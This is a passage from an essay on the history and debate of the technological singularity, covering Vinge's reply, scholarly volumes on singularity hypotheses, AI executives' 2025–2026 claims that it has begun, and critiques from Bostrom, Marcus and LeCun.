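Vinge gave the best answer to the comparison in his reply to the symposium. He admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's comment. He noticed that Yudkowsky called the singularity both good and inevitable. He wrote that many successful ideologies had used this combination, which persuades people "independent of the truth of the underlying claims", but that such a claim is sometimes true.

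The claim's resemblance to religion makes other people's belief in it weaker evidence that it is true, but is not evidence against it. If someone longs for immortality so much that she would expect the singularity whatever the facts were, her expectation gives nobody else a reason to expect it. Kurzweil may have such a motive. His doctor and co-author, Terry Grossman, wrote in *The Futurist* that Kurzweil took more than 200 supplement pills a day, and in their joint book they promised to help readers live long enough to live forever. The comparison with religion fits some versions of the claim less well, such as Good's argument about machine designers, which does not involve eternal life.

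### The academic volumes

Scholars later tried to make the idea testable. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume that Amnon Eden and colleagues edited in 2012, used the plural because its contributors discussed several different claims. A singularity hypothesis in this sense predicts that growth in a specified quantity, such as machine intelligence, will accelerate and cause a break in human history. This definition answered Hanson's old complaint about vagueness, since critics could now ask for evidence for each part. The editors included critical chapters, among them Modis's argument that the singularity can't happen and one by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues arguing that belief in it is a matter of faith.

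In 2020 Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire edited *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, which approached the singularity through the long-run history of life and civilisation. Korotayev used "singularity" to mean the date given by his fitted curves, so he could accept one in this century without expecting superhuman machines.

### The announcements of 2026

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in its "foothills", which implies that the singularity itself was still ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that it had begun. Altman wrote in June 2025, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, that people were past the event horizon. In January 2026 Musk posted on X that we had entered the singularity, without saying what he meant.

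Altman describes a gradual singularity, in which each new marvel soon becomes routine and people hardly notice how fast things are changing. This is the accelerating change view, although he uses the term "event horizon" from Vinge's view, which holds that the future beyond the singularity can't be predicted. Altman, by contrast, went on to predict what AI would do in 2026 and 2027. His definition makes the claim easy to defend, because AI is plainly improving fast, but the claim no longer requires a machine that has greater general intelligence than people or directs itself. Smart uses a stricter test, recursive self-improvement, and says AI has crossed that threshold, though he counts improvement that people still help with.

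The critics compared current AI with a general mind. Bostrom's remark that it is always the AI's first day at the job is about the ability to learn from experience, which every human employee has. Since 1998 he has treated superintelligence as separate from the speed of change, so he could accept all of Altman's claims about speed and still say that the machines lack something essential.

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models can't be trusted to reason about problems unlike those in their training data. Yann LeCun thinks that they don't understand the physical world and that training them on more text won't change this. Both therefore reject the idea that today's methods have brought machines close to exceeding human intelligence. Riemer and Peter go further and reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence.

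The results of 2026 have weakened some of these objections. The Riemann proof went beyond repeating familiar answers, and language models have begun to control robots. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, because agents still often fail at long jobs. Bostrom's objection has weakened the least, because models still depend on notes to carry what they learn from one session to the next.
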